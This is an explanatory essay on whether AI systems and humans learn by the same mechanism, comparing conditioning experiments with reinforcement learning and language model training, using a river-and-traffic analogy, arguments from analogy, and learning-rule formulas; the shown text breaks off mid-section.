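# Do AI systems and humans learn in the same way? Why similar descriptions of learning do not establish a shared mechanism

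## What does it mean to say that an AI learns as a human does?

Conditioning is learning by animals or people from events that occur together or from the consequences of their actions. In engineering, reinforcement learning is a family of methods for changing a computer system so that its actions earn more of a numerical reward. Both can be described as a learner coming to repeat whatever brought a reward. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever presses it more often, and a game-playing program that scores a point for each win comes to favor the moves that led to winning. Developers now use reward to train chatbots and other AI systems, and writers often explain these systems in the language of animal training or child-rearing.

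Some comparisons of AI and human learning assert more than a likeness. Crair (2025), in *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs*, wrote that "AI and animals share associative mechanisms", where association means linking an action or a signal with what follows it. The University of Rochester's *How artificial general intelligence could learn like a human* opens by saying that training AI systems is "not unlike raising a child". Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that developers grow their models more than they build them, and compared the models to a child's developing brain.

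These remarks are for a general audience, and none includes a definition. They also describe different things. Raising a child involves what parents do and how the child turns out. Brain development is a biological process. A mechanism is the set of parts and operations that produces what a system does. An AI system could resemble a person in one of these respects and not in the others.

### Conditioning

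In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event signals another. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov measured how much dogs salivated. One dog salivated little until it received food, then produced about six drops over several seconds. Pavlov then began sounding a metronome shortly before giving the food. After several pairings, the dog salivated in response to the metronome as it had to the food.

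In operant (or instrumental) conditioning, an animal learns from the consequences of its actions. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes with food in view outside. To open one of the boxes, a cat had to press a platform, claw at a string and push a bar. At first the cats scratched and bit at everything until some movement happened to work. Over repeated trials their escape times fell, for example from 300 seconds to 6 or 7. Thorndike generalized such results as the law of effect: a response closely followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur in it, while a response followed by discomfort becomes less likely.

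Thorndike wrote of connections growing stronger, but he had measured escape times. B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who named operant conditioning, would not have considered this a defect. He held that psychology should study only behavior that an observer can measure, without reference to an "inner agent". Laws of conditioning in Skinner's tradition describe what animals do when food or punishment depends on their behavior, but do not specify what changes inside the animal.

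### Reinforcement learning in engineering

In an engineer's reinforcement learning problem, the agent is the part of the system that selects actions. At each step it is in some situation, called a state, and after it acts it receives a number, called the reward. Its policy determines which action it takes in each state. A learning method changes the policy to increase the total reward over the long run. Because reward may come late, as in a game where only the last move settles the result, many methods also estimate each state's value, which is the expected total reward from that state onward. The agent also has to try actions whose results are still uncertain, since otherwise it would never find better ones.

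Reinforcement learning does not require a computer. In the early 1960s Donald Michie described a device made of matchboxes that learned to play tic-tac-toe. Each box stood for one position and held colored beads, with a different color for each possible move. To choose a move, the operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes used or removed them, depending on the result, so moves that had led to good results became more likely. This process meets the engineers' definition of reinforcement learning. The law of effect also describes it fairly well, except that added beads take the place of satisfaction.

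Reinforcement learning differs from most other machine learning in the kind of feedback it uses. Barto's memoir *Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contrasts it with supervised learning, in which a program receives the correct output for each training example and adjusts itself to reduce its error. A reward doesn't specify the correct output. Barto compares it to a film critic's rating, since a critic can dislike a film without any idea of what a better one would be like. A system that learns from reward therefore has to generate and test alternatives and keep what scores well.

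Barto recalls being surprised in the late 1970s to find that AI researchers who believed they were studying trial and error had mostly been studying error correction. Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff, for instance, likened their 1960 learning program to a boss who looks for a better worker "by trial and error experimentation". That description would have suited a cat in one of Thorndike's boxes, but the program learned differently, by correcting itself against known answers. In this case, a shared vocabulary hid a difference in how learning worked, even from experts describing their own machines.

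### How developers train a language model

A language model is a large artificial neural network, a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. It produces text one piece at a time. Developers train it in stages, only some of which use reward.

The longest stage of training is predicting text. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the word that actually came next becomes more probable. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist whom the University of Rochester interviewed, puts the amount of text at trillions of words, which would take a human tens of thousands of lifetimes to read. This is error correction in Barto's sense, because the text always contains the right answer. For most of the training of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, no one had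 to label anything because the next word served as the label, although Crair describes the models as products of data that people had labeled. After this stage, people write examples of good replies, and the network learns to predict those as well.

Training on human feedback introduces a reward. People rate or compare the model's replies, and the developers turn these judgments into a score. Usually they train a second network to imitate the raters' judgments, so that it can score far more replies than people could read. Further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This is trial and error in a way that learning to predict text is not, because the model has to produce replies before anyone can judge them.

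Developers also reward models for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics question with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, the program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In autumn 2024, OpenAI announced its "reasoning" models, which it trained with reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1, and the method has since become standard. Crair quotes DeepSeek's explanation that "we simply provide it with the right incentives", which is similar to how an animal trainer might describe training an animal.

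After training, a model's weights do not change in ordinary use. The model can adapt to what is in its prompt, which engineers call in-context learning, but its knowledge is, as Kanan says, effectively frozen. This weakens the comparison with a child, who keeps learning while using earlier lessons. Kanan gives the example of an infant who masters basic motor control, then walking, then running, with each skill building on the last. He says that current language models do not show this kind of cumulative learning and that his laboratory is trying to add it. The comparison with raising a child is therefore partly a research aim, and the interview that follows it gives some good reasons to doubt it as a description.

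### From Skinner's pigeons to Sutton and Barto

Conditioning and reinforcement learning resemble each other largely because one borrowed from the other. In 1943 Skinner began a secret project to guide bombs with pigeons. He gave the birds food for pecking at the right target on aerial photographs, and planned to house them in the nose of the bomb, where their pecks at a projected image would steer it. The military never used the system, but the project convinced Skinner that the pigeon was an excellent instrument for research on learning, a practical bird that "can be made into a machine".

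The idea of making a machine learn like an animal dates back at least to 1948, when the mathematician Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" in a report. When its instructions didn't specify what to do, the machine would make a random choice and record it tentatively. A pain signal would cancel the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal would make them permanent. Turing did little to develop the idea. Psychologists gradually moved away from B. F. Skinner's ideas after the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked his theory of language, and many AI researchers of the following decades tried to write down explicit rules for human thinking.

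Andrew Barto and his student Richard Sutton went back to the older psychology. In the late 1970s Barto was working on a project to assess the physiologist Harry Klopf's hypothesis that single neurons are hedonists. Klopf proposed that each neuron adjusts its connections to get more of a local equivalent of pleasure and less of a local equivalent of pain, which amounts to a law of effect for cells. Sutton had studied psychology as an undergraduate. He told Crair that he "was mining the psychological literature for animals", and said of the approach he and Barto developed, "It's basically instrumental learning." They kept two parts of the law of effect, search (trying different actions in a situation) and memory (associating the situation with the actions that had worked there). Their textbook came out in 1998, and they won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science.

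The best-known product of this line of work is AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It started with only the rules, received +1 for every win and −1 for every loss, and within 40 days could beat the world's best players. Popular accounts now connect animal learning to current AI systems. The Harvard Gazette's *Pivotal role of reinforcement learning in modern large language models* starts with a rat that gets a treat for pressing a lever after a light comes on, and draws "an important thread" from there to ChatGPT.

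This history weakens the resemblance as evidence of a shared mechanism. One field took its description of learning from the other, so it is not surprising that the description fits both. If the two fields had arrived at it without any contact, their agreement would have pointed to some common principle. Moreover, Sutton and Barto adopted a principle about actions and their consequences, and because they were not trying to rebuild a rat's nervous system, they could implement it in any way that made an efficient program.

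Some of the similarity arose independently rather than through borrowing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two lines of work. In 1972, the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a model of classical conditioning in which an animal learns from the difference between what it expected and what it got. Meanwhile, applied mathematicians were developing algorithms for Markov decision processes, which formally describe choices that bring rewards and change the chooser's situation. Some of these algorithms turned out to share features with the psychologists' models. Such independent agreement deserves more weight than a borrowed phrase, though how much depends on how closely the equations match.

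Biologists have since started to borrow from computer science in turn. Johan Lind of Stockholm University, who draws on Sutton and Barto to model animal behavior, speaks of an "associative learning paradox". *What can associative learning do for planning?* argues that computer scientists get credit for humanlike behavior produced by associative learning, while students of animal behavior often dismiss such learning as too simple to explain a chimpanzee's tool use. The complaint is partly fair, because a program that masters Go through reward shows that learning from reward can produce complex behavior. But only evidence about chimpanzees can show whether they acquire their skill with tools that way.

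### One name for three subjects

The term "reinforcement learning" means different things in different sciences. Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins (2021) distinguish three uses in *What do reinforcement learning models measure?*. In machine learning, the term refers to a class of problems and the algorithms that solve them. Psychologists use it for a process in which an organism learns directly from the rewards and punishments it has experienced, rather than from instructions, for example. Neuroscientists usually use it for a particular brain network that includes the striatum, a structure deep below the cortex, and the cells that release the chemical dopamine.

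The three overlap only in part. The brain network also helps control movement, which need not involve learning from reward, and people can learn from reward with the help of brain systems outside that network. In one dataset that Eckstein and colleagues reanalyzed, 187 participants learned from feedback which response went with which picture. The researchers fitted a standard reinforcement learning model to the results and estimated its learning rate, which sets how far each outcome shifts the learner's estimate. The learning rate seemed not to change with age when there were three pictures to learn, but it rose with age when there were five. The conflict disappeared once the researchers added working memory to the model. When there were only a few pictures, the participants had mostly been holding the right answers in mind.

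A child can improve through reward, and a reinforcement learning model can fit the child's scores, even when the child relies heavily on short-term recall. The claim that people and AI systems both use reinforcement learning could therefore be true in the psychologist's sense of the term but false in the neuroscientist's.

### Functional descriptions and mechanisms

The neuroscientist David Marr offered a way to distinguish such statements. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level concerns the representations the system uses and the steps it takes to transform them. The implementation level concerns the physical means that carry out those steps.

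Marr illustrated these levels with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds, and the theory of addition covers everything it is supposed to do. At the algorithmic level, it might use Arabic numerals, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. Another register could use binary and get the same totals. At the level of implementation, the digits might be positions on a metal wheel or electrical states in a circuit. A customer cannot tell from the receipt alone which kind of register printed it.

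"It repeats what brought a reward" is a functional description, meaning that it describes what a system does but not how. It is true of Thorndike's cats, AlphaGo Zero and Michie's matchboxes. An account of the mechanism must also identify which quantities the system stores, what changes them after a reward, and what physically holds them. For the matchboxes, that account is short and complete. For a language model, engineers can write down the training procedure exactly, but they understand much less about what the trained network does with its weights. For a cat or a person, much of the account is still disputed.

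Two learners given the same task and the same feedback may approach it differently. Crair reports an experiment in which the psychologist Ed Wasserman trained pigeons to sort discs marked with parallel black lines of various widths and tilts. The birds succeeded by practice. Undergraduates who tried the same task looked for a rule, and several failed. Most eventually succeeded, but only after they stopped looking for a rule and began to rely on a feel for the categories. There was no rule to find, but even if there had been, a record of who sorted the discs correctly would not distinguish a student who had found it from a pigeon that had practiced.

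### Three claims

"AI learns as we do" can mean at least three things, each stronger than the one before.

- The feedback claim: AI systems and humans both improve through feedback on what they do.
- The rule claim: both follow the same learning rule, so that the same formula or procedure determines how each of them changes after an experience.
- The parts claim: both carry out that rule by corresponding parts, so that whatever does a given job in one has a counterpart in the other, and a disturbance to either counterpart has a matching effect.

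Anyone can establish the feedback claim by watching performance over time, and it is plainly true of systems trained by reward. It is also true of the matchboxes, so accepting it commits us to little. The rule claim can be false even when the feedback claim is true. Michie's operator followed the same bead rule however predictable the win had been, whereas animals learn little from a reward they already expect. The parts claim could be false even if the formulas matched exactly, because philosophers and engineers know of many functions that quite different physical systems can perform.

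Crair's sentence about shared associative mechanisms is hard to place on this scale. Crair argues that AI is closer to a pigeon than to a human reasoner, quotes Sutton dismissing talk of "reasoning" in language models as marketing, and then adds that people share the pigeon's ancient ways of learning from experience. "Mechanism" may mean only learning by association, which is close to the feedback claim and easy to accept. It could just as well mean that something in the computer works the way something in the bird works. The article's evidence consists of pigeons that learned to sort pictures, programs that learned to win games, and the history of how engineers came by the idea, and it amply supports the first, weaker reading.

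Systems that work in quite different ways can all improve through feedback, so the fact that AI systems and humans both do may suggest a shared mechanism but cannot establish one. The objection to the analogy is that people often treat evidence of this similarity as evidence that the two use the same learning rule or have similar parts.

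## What does the comparison of a river and a highway prove?

A river and a highway can illustrate this objection. Suppose that both run between the same two towns. The argument then goes as follows.

1. The river and the highway both connect the two towns, and both carry a flow from one to the other.
2. Water cut the river's channel without any plan, whereas engineers planned the highway and crews built it.
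3. So different processes can produce the same outcome.
4. Therefore, a shared outcome does not entail a shared mechanism.

In the case of learning, the shared outcome is that AI systems and people both come to repeat what brought a reward.

The argument is sound because it concludes only that the same outcome does not guarantee the same mechanism, and one counterexample is enough to show that. But the example is rather weak, because "connects two towns and carries a flow" is so vague that it would also fit a railway, a pipeline or a footpath. A defender of the AI comparison could reply that animal learning and machine learning resemble each other much more exactly than a river and a highway do, and that some of the same equations describe both.

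The example also conflates how each link came to exist, which is the subject of step 2, with how it carries its flow today. A canal, like a highway, differs from a river in origin, yet the same forces move the water in canals and rivers. For learning, too, how training produced an ability and how the trained system uses it are separate questions, and answering one may not answer the other.

Rivers and highways are a more demanding example. They share an exact mathematical description, and we understand the workings of both well enough to compare them.

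### One theory for floods and traffic

Lighthill and Whitham (1955), in *On kinematic waves*, used one theory to describe floods in long rivers and traffic on long, crowded roads. They took their approach to traffic from theories of river floods and of airflow around supersonic projectiles. Like Sutton and Barto with the law of effect, they borrowed a description from one subject and applied it to another.

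The theory uses two quantities. Density, written k, is the amount per unit of length. On a road it is the number of vehicles per mile, and in a river it is the cross-section of the water, which grows with depth. Flow, written q, is the amount that passes a fixed point per unit of time. Cars do not appear or vanish between junctions, and neither does water between tributaries. If more enters a stretch than leaves it, the density there has to rise. In symbols, with t for time and x for distance along the road or river, this conservation law is

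∂k/∂t + ∂q/∂x = 0

The first term is how fast the density at a place is rising, and the second is how fast the flow increases with distance.

The conservation law has two unknowns, so it predicts little by itself. Lighthill and Whitham added the hypothesis that at any given place the density determines the flow. A single curve of flow against density then sums up how a stretch of road or river behaves. It follows that a small change in density travels along at the speed

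c = dq/dk

which is the slope of the curve.

Lighthill and Whitham explained this result with two cyclists on a path beside the road, one behind the other, riding at the same steady speed U. Each counts the cars that pass them minus the cars they pass, which comes to q − kU per unit of time. Suppose they choose U so that their counts agree. The number of cars between them then stays constant, and each cyclist keeps riding beside the same flow, so both are moving with the wave. This requires U to equal the difference in flow q between the two cyclists divided by the difference in density k, which for small differences is the slope of the curve.

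A wave in this sense is a change in how crowded the cars are, and it doesn't have to move with the cars. When one driver brakes and the driver behind brakes in response, the slowing travels backward along the line even though every car is still moving forward.

Because flow is density times speed (q = kv), the formula for the wave can also be written as

c = v + k(dv/dk)

In this version, the second term has a different sign for roads and rivers. Drivers slow down as the road fills, so the term is negative and the wave always travels backward relative to the cars. A river usually runs faster as it gets deeper, because gravity pulls on the whole depth of water while friction acts only at the bed. The term is then positive, and the wave travels faster than the water.

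### The same equation with different results

In 1935, the traffic engineer Bruce Greenshields plotted the speed of cars against their density and drew a straight line through the points. Suppose that cars travel at 60 mph on an empty road and that traffic stops at 200 vehicles per mile. For a density of k vehicles per mile, the line gives a speed of v = 60(1 − k/200), a flow of q = 60k(1 − k/200) and a wave speed of c = 60(1 − k/100).

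At 50 vehicles per mile, cars travel at 45 mph and 2,250 pass each hour. At 150 vehicles per mile, they travel at 15 mph and the same number pass each hour. Someone who only counted cars at the roadside could not tell the open road from the congested one. But the waves move forward at 30 mph on the open road and backward at 30 mph on the congested one.

For a wide river with a regular bed, a standard law of friction makes the flow proportional to depth to the power 3/2. The slope of that curve is the speed of the flood, and it is one and a half times the speed of the water. If the water moves at 4 mph, the flood moves at 6 mph.

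| | Road, 50 vehicles per mile | Road, 150 vehicles per mile | Wide river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the cars or water | 45 mph | 15 mph | 4 mph |
| Speed of the wave | 30 mph forward | 30 mph backward | 6 mph forward |
| Change in flow from 10% more density | +6% | −23% | +15% |

On the congested road, 10% more cars raises the density to 165 per mile. Their speed drops to 10.5 mph, and the flow falls from 2,250 to about 1,730 cars an hour. In the river, 10% more depth makes the water run about 5% faster and raises the flow by 15%. A small deliberate change can distinguish two systems that look alike when left alone, but it has to be made under the right conditions. On a quiet road, more density still increases the flow and the waves still move forward, so someone who had studied only quiet roads would have found them much more like rivers.

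The theory also predicts sudden jumps in density, which Lighthill and Whitham called kinematic shock waves, but they form in different places in the two systems. In a flood, the parts that carry the most water travel fastest and catch up with the shallower water ahead, so the steep part forms at the front. A dense patch of traffic moves more slowly than the lighter traffic behind it, so the steep part forms at the rear. Drivers therefore brake rather suddenly when they reach the patch but speed up only gradually as they leave it.

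These numbers simplify both systems. Greenshields had no observations over a large middle range of densities, where Lighthill and Whitham thought the true speeds were probably below the straight line. The power of 3/2 holds for a wide channel of regular shape, and another common friction law gives a flood wave 5/3 as fast as the water. Lighthill and Whitham said in 1955 that their traffic predictions agreed with experience in general character, but that nobody yet knew how well the numbers would agree.

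### What the shared equation leaves out

The theory can cover both systems because it contains no forces. In his lecture *River Waves*, Lighthill explained that he and Whitham called these waves "kinematic" because they follow from the conservation law once density determines flow. Ordinary water waves, by contrast, depend on Newton's second law, which relates force to acceleration. The theory starts from a curve showing how flow depends on density and does not describe what causes that dependence.

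In the river, the curve depends mostly on the balance between gravity and friction, together with the shape of the bed. Natural beds are so irregular that Lighthill thought only observation could supply the curve. On the road, the curve depends on how people drive. British measurements showed that the average distance between the fronts of successive cars was about 17 feet in standing traffic and grew by about 1.2 feet for each extra mile per hour. That is roughly the distance drivers would need to avoid hitting a car that braked suddenly if they took 0.8 seconds to react, and a river has no equivalent of reaction time.

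Lighthill also applied the equation to small particles settling in a liquid, which sink more slowly as they become more crowded, and to groups of ordinary water waves, where the conserved quantity is the number of crests. Since the same equation fits floods, traffic, sediment and wave crests, we can hardly infer from the fit what moves any of them.

Even for rivers, the shared theory was not always enough. In the discussion after the lecture, the mathematician J. J. Stoker said that his group could not have based its flood forecasts for the Ohio River on kinematic waves. Tributaries sometimes poured in so much water that the main flood moved upstream, but the kinematic theory allows only one wave speed at each point. Stoker's group used the full equations, including the one for the water's momentum, which is a part of the river's mechanics that a road does not share. The river heights they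 computed over 16 days differed from the observed ones by inches. Lighthill agreed with him.

### Daganzo's criticism

From the early 1970s, some traffic researchers tried to make the 1955 theory more realistic by adding a second equation for how the speed of traffic changes, like the momentum equation in fluid theory. These "second-order" models included a pressure-like term to represent drivers anticipating the density ahead, and another that moved the speed toward the one suited to the current density.

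Daganzo (1995), in *Requiem for second-order fluid approximations of traffic flow*, argued that this could make the theory worse. A particle of fluid responds to pressure from in front and behind, whereas a driver responds mostly to what is in front. In second-order models, cars arriving at the back of a queue could squeeze it from behind, and a disturbance could overtake the traffic, so what happened behind a car would affect what it did next. In some conditions, these models predicted that cars would travel backward. Daganzo also objected that "unlike molecules, vehicles have personalities". A timid driver stays timid after an aggressive one has overtaken.

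Daganzo noted that the 1955 theory did not make this last error. Lighthill and Whitham had taken from rivers only the conservation law and the idea of a curve relating flow to density. Later researchers introduced the error when they also borrowed an account of how the parts of a fluid push on one another.

Several groups then tried to fix the models. In 2000, Aw and Rascle proposed one in which no disturbance travels faster than the cars. Other researchers modeled drivers as responding to conditions some distance ahead, or divided the traffic into classes so that slow and fast drivers remained distinct.

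Helbing and Johansson (2008), in *On the Controversy around Daganzo's Requiem …*, accepted most of Daganzo's criticisms but rejected the complaint about disturbances that overtake the traffic. They found such disturbances even in a model of individual cars in which each driver reacts only to the car ahead. In their simulation, several cars in a row started below the speed that suited their spacing, with the rearmost car furthest below it. The rearmost car accelerated first, then the one ahead of it, and the change of speed moved forward through the line. Each car was only returning to its own preferred speed, although it looked as though each was pushing the one in front. The pattern soon died out. The result illustrates the original objection, because pushing from behind would also have produced a forward-moving pattern.

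### Two clocks and two students

Treating a shared outcome as proof of a shared mechanism is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. The argument is that if two systems share a mechanism, they will produce the same outcome, and since they do produce the same outcome, they must share a mechanism. This is invalid because different mechanisms might produce the same outcome.

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, found reasoning of this kind in research that compares artificial neural networks with the brain. Researchers show that a network's responses correlate with human behavior or brain activity, and then write as if the network did what people do. Guest and Martin compare this to looking at two mantelpiece clocks that look identical, though one contains clockwork and the other a microchip. Both show the time, but you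 cannot learn how one works by opening the other.

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) used the clocks in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, a reply to the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi, who had argued that language models refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language. They added an example that Rosa Cao of Stanford University had put to Piantadosi in a public discussion. Two students pass an exam, one by understanding the material and the other by cheating.

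The exam is the more useful comparison for AI because the two students would probably not keep performing alike, whereas two good clocks could agree for years. A new question or a supervised room might expose the cheat. So when two systems behave alike on one test, it matters whether they would also behave alike on a harder or less familiar one. Kodner and colleagues also point to evidence other than test results. We know birds do not fly as jets do because we know animals do not burn jet fuel, and a teacher can identify a probable cheat by catching the student passing notes.

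### How much evidence a shared outcome provides

An invalid argument can still give its conclusion some support. Wet streets make it more likely that it has rained, even though they don't prove it, since someone may have washed them. Similarly, a shared outcome is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism when the outcome would be unlikely without one.

Suppose that, before hearing about the outcome, you put the odds that two systems share a mechanism at 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. Suppose also that the outcome is 0.9 likely if they share a mechanism and 0.6 likely if they do not. Bayes's rule says to multiply the original odds by the ratio of those two numbers:

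1/4 × 0.9/0.6 = 3/8

The outcome has raised the probability of a shared mechanism from 20% to about 27% (odds of 3 to 8), but the mechanisms still probably differ.

The result depends mostly on the figure of 0.6, the probability of the outcome without a shared mechanism. If that probability were only 0.1, the same calculation would give odds of 9 to 4, or 69%. If the outcome were 0.9 likely with or without a shared mechanism, it would be no evidence. Much of the dispute about AI and human learning is over this number. Michie's matchboxes show that improvement through reward is easy to achieve, which raises the number. Some researchers reply that harder tasks have few possible solutions, which would lower it.

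With the original figures, a failure to match would shift the odds more than a match does. The outcome would be absent with probability 0.1 if the systems shared a mechanism and 0.4 if they did not, so the odds of a shared mechanism would fall from 1:4 to 1:16, a probability of about 6%. Kodner and colleagues likewise hold that failures are more informative than successes when researchers test language models as models of human cognition, though they add that one network's failure does not rule out every network. Guest and Martin notice that researchers often treat the two cases unequally. Researchers count a match with people in a network's favor as a model of the mind, but when a network labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon because of changes that no person could see, they tend to conclude that the network needs adjusting.

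Several resemblances often follow from the same features, so counting each one separately can overstate the evidence for a shared mechanism. Rivers and roads both have waves, both form sudden jumps and both obey the same formula for how fast a jump moves, but all three resemblances follow from the conservation law and the curve. Someone who already knew that both systems had those two features would learn nothing more about their mechanisms from the other three. This is a problem for the philosopher John Stuart Mill's view that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. Similarly, "it improves with practice", "it comes to prefer what pays" and "it stops doing what fails" may all describe the same fact about a learner.

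Other resemblances provide no evidence of further similarity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same color as", applied to swans, and "is congruent with", applied to line segments, have the same logical properties. For instance, if A is the same color as B, and B is the same color as C, then A is the same color as C, and the same is true of congruence. Swans of the same color are often found in groups, but that gives us no reason to think congruent line segments are too.

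### What makes an analogy a good one

An argument from analogy starts from known similarities between two systems and concludes that a further feature of one also belongs to the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has found an acceptable general rule for when such arguments succeed, though philosophers have proposed conditions.

In 1966, Mary Hesse proposed three conditions that an analogy in science must meet. The two systems must resemble each other in observable ways, and not only in the mathematics that describes them. The known similarities must be causally related to the feature in question. The second system must not have been shown to lack an essential property or causal relation of the first. Hesse's example for this last condition was the theory of heat, which physicists had developed by comparing heat with a flowing fluid. In Hesse's view, the comparison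 became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids. Traffic is conserved, at least between junctions, where no vehicles enter or leave the road.

These conditions are too strict. Mathematicians draw good analogies between things that nobody can observe, and physicists have often started from a shared equation. Ohm's law for electric current in a wire, for example, has the same form as Poiseuille's law for fluid in a pipe. A known causal link isn't always necessary either. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its color, its crooked path and its smell. He knew that metal points attracted the fluid, and suggested testing whether they attracted lightning too. His suggestion was reasonable, even though he had no causal account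 of how the twelve properties were connected with attraction to metal points.

The conditions Paul Bartha published in 2010 fit such cases better. In the first system, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the further feature. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the second system, with no critical difference to prevent it. Which differences are critical depends on the conclusion.

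Bartha's conditions explain why the river was a good guide to traffic in 1955 and a poor one later. Lighthill and Whitham wanted to conclude that changes in crowding travel along a road as waves. In a river, such waves depend on conservation and on a link between density and flow. Roads have both, and the presence of drivers doesn't affect this conclusion. The second-order models, however, had to describe how each car responds to its neighbors. In a fluid, the corresponding response depends on pressure, which acts in both directions, so drivers' habit of looking ahead is a critical difference.

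The same test applies to learning. People and AI systems both improve through reward. This would be strong evidence that both follow a particular learning rule if improvement required that rule. But Michie's matchboxes improved by a rule that animals do not follow, so improvement alone does not show which rule a learner follows. A more specific similarity, such as a pattern of errors that few rules would produce, could be stronger evidence.

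The philosopher John Norton goes further and argues that facts about the particular subject, not a general form of argument, justify an analogy. Guest and Martin borrow one of his examples. If you measure the melting point of one sample of a chemical element, you can rely on it for other samples, because an element is uniform. You cannot do the same with wax, because "wax" covers various mixtures that melt at different temperatures. The two inferences have the same form, so we can tell the good one from the bad one only by knowing about the materials. Before inferring anything from the shared label "reinforcement learning", we would want to know whether it refers to something uniform, as the name of an element does, or to a variety of things, as "wax" does. Eckstein and colleagues distinguish three uses of the term, which suggests that it is closer to "wax".

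### What the argument leaves standing

The comparison of a river and a highway does not prove that AI systems and people learn differently, because things with similar descriptions can also share a mechanism. Guest and Martin accept that a model might turn out to be exactly like human cognition. They object only to inferring this from matching behavior.

We know that the river and the highway differ because we have separate knowledge of how valleys form and how crews build roads. Step 2 of the argument is just a statement of that knowledge. To make a similar claim about learning, we would have to study the learners themselves. Kodner and colleagues do give separate reasons to think that language models work differently from people, including that the models need far more text. Those reasons have to be judged separately, because the clocks and the exam don't support them.

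The shared description is still true and useful. Cars obey the conservation law as strictly as water does, and traffic engineers were right to use it. Likewise, people and many AI systems both come to repeat what was rewarded, and knowing this can help predict what they will do.

In a coarse description, the river and the highway share a mechanism. Each carries a conserved quantity whose flow depends on its density, and this is enough to explain why both have waves. In a more detailed description, the mechanisms differ, because gravity and friction make deeper water run faster, while drivers' caution makes denser traffic move more slowly. Anyone who says that AI systems and people learn by the same mechanism therefore has to say how detailed a description they mean.

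## Do the training updates of AI systems match the rules of conditioning?

Comparing formulas is one way to test the claim that AI systems and people follow the same learning rule. Psychologists propose learning rules for animals as hypotheses and test them against behavior, whereas engineers choose an AI system's rule and write it into the training program. Some formulas from the two fields are nearly identical, but the closest matches are not always between rules that both fields describe in terms of reward.

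### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In Rescorla and Wagner's model of classical conditioning, each signal, such as a tone before food, has an associative strength, V, which measures how strongly the animal expects the food because of that signal. After a trial, the strength of each signal that was present changes by

ΔV = αβ(R − V_total)

Here ΔV is the change in strength, and R is the size of the reward (strictly, the greatest strength that this reward can support). V_total is the sum of the strengths of all the signals present, which represents how much food the animal expected. α depends on the signal and β on the reward, and their product is the learning rate. The difference R − V_total is the reward prediction error, and when it is zero the animal learns nothing, however large the reward.

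Suppose the learning rate is 0.3, the reward is 1 and a tone starts with a strength of 0. On the first trial, the error is 1, so the strength rises to 0.30. On the second, the error is 0.70, which adds 0.21 and brings the strength to 0.51. The third trial brings it to 0.66.

Engineers already had essentially this formula, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960 for a learning program. According to *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, equivalence to Rescorla and Wagner's model became a benchmark for neural-network models, which often achieved it by incorporating the Widrow-Hoff rule.

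The Rescorla-Wagner rule of conditioning matches the Widrow-Hoff rule for training machines almost exactly. But the Widrow-Hoff rule learns by error correction, which Barto distinguished from learning by reward. The R in the formula acts as the correct answer for the prediction to reach, and the formula does not select an action. Rescorla and Wagner assumed only that a stronger association would make the animal's response stronger or more likely.

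### The temporal-difference error

Rescorla and Wagner treated a whole trial as one event. Temporal-difference methods, which Sutton and Barto helped to develop, update predictions from moment to moment. The error at time t is

δ_t = R_{t+1} + γV(S_{t+1}) − V(S_t)

S_t is the state at time t, and V(S_t) is its estimated value, the total reward the learner expects from then on. R_{t+1} is the reward at the next step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner then adds αδ_t to V(S_t), where α is again a learning rate. If the episode ends with the reward, no further reward is expected, so the error becomes R − V, as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

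Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning a game at 0.5, then at 0.7 one move later, before the game has ended or any reward has arrived. With no discounting, the error is 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.3, this change between estimates raises the estimate for the earlier position to 0.56.

Sutton and Barto also proposed a version of this rule as a model of classical conditioning, so it serves both as an engineering method and as a theory of how animals learn. Many game-playing programs learned with similar rules, including TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon in the early 1990s, and DeepMind's Atari programs. AlphaGo Zero is a partial exception. It trained its value estimates on the final result of each game, and trained its choice of moves to match the results of a search through possible continuations.

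### The policy gradient

A policy gradient changes the probabilities of actions directly. After the learner takes action a in state s, its weights change by

Δθ = α(R − b) ∇ log π(a|s)

The symbol θ stands for all the weights, α for the step size and R for the reward. The baseline, b, is the score that the reward is compared with, and the difference, R − b, is the action's advantage. The policy, π(a|s), is the probability of choosing action a in state s. The last term, ∇ log π(a|s), lists, for each weight, how fast the logarithm of that probability would rise if the weight increased. The update therefore makes the action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

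The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the chosen action. Setting it to 0 or to 1,000 leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged, though a poor choice makes individual updates much noisier. Policy gradients with and without a baseline are therefore versions of the same method, although they can behave very differently on a given trial.

*Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) reports that the reinforcement learning algorithms that developers most often use on language models belong to this class. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, dates from 1992.

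### Two similar curves

Suppose that a learner chooses between two responses and only the first earns a reward of 1. The learner keeps a score for each response, and the probability of choosing the first is

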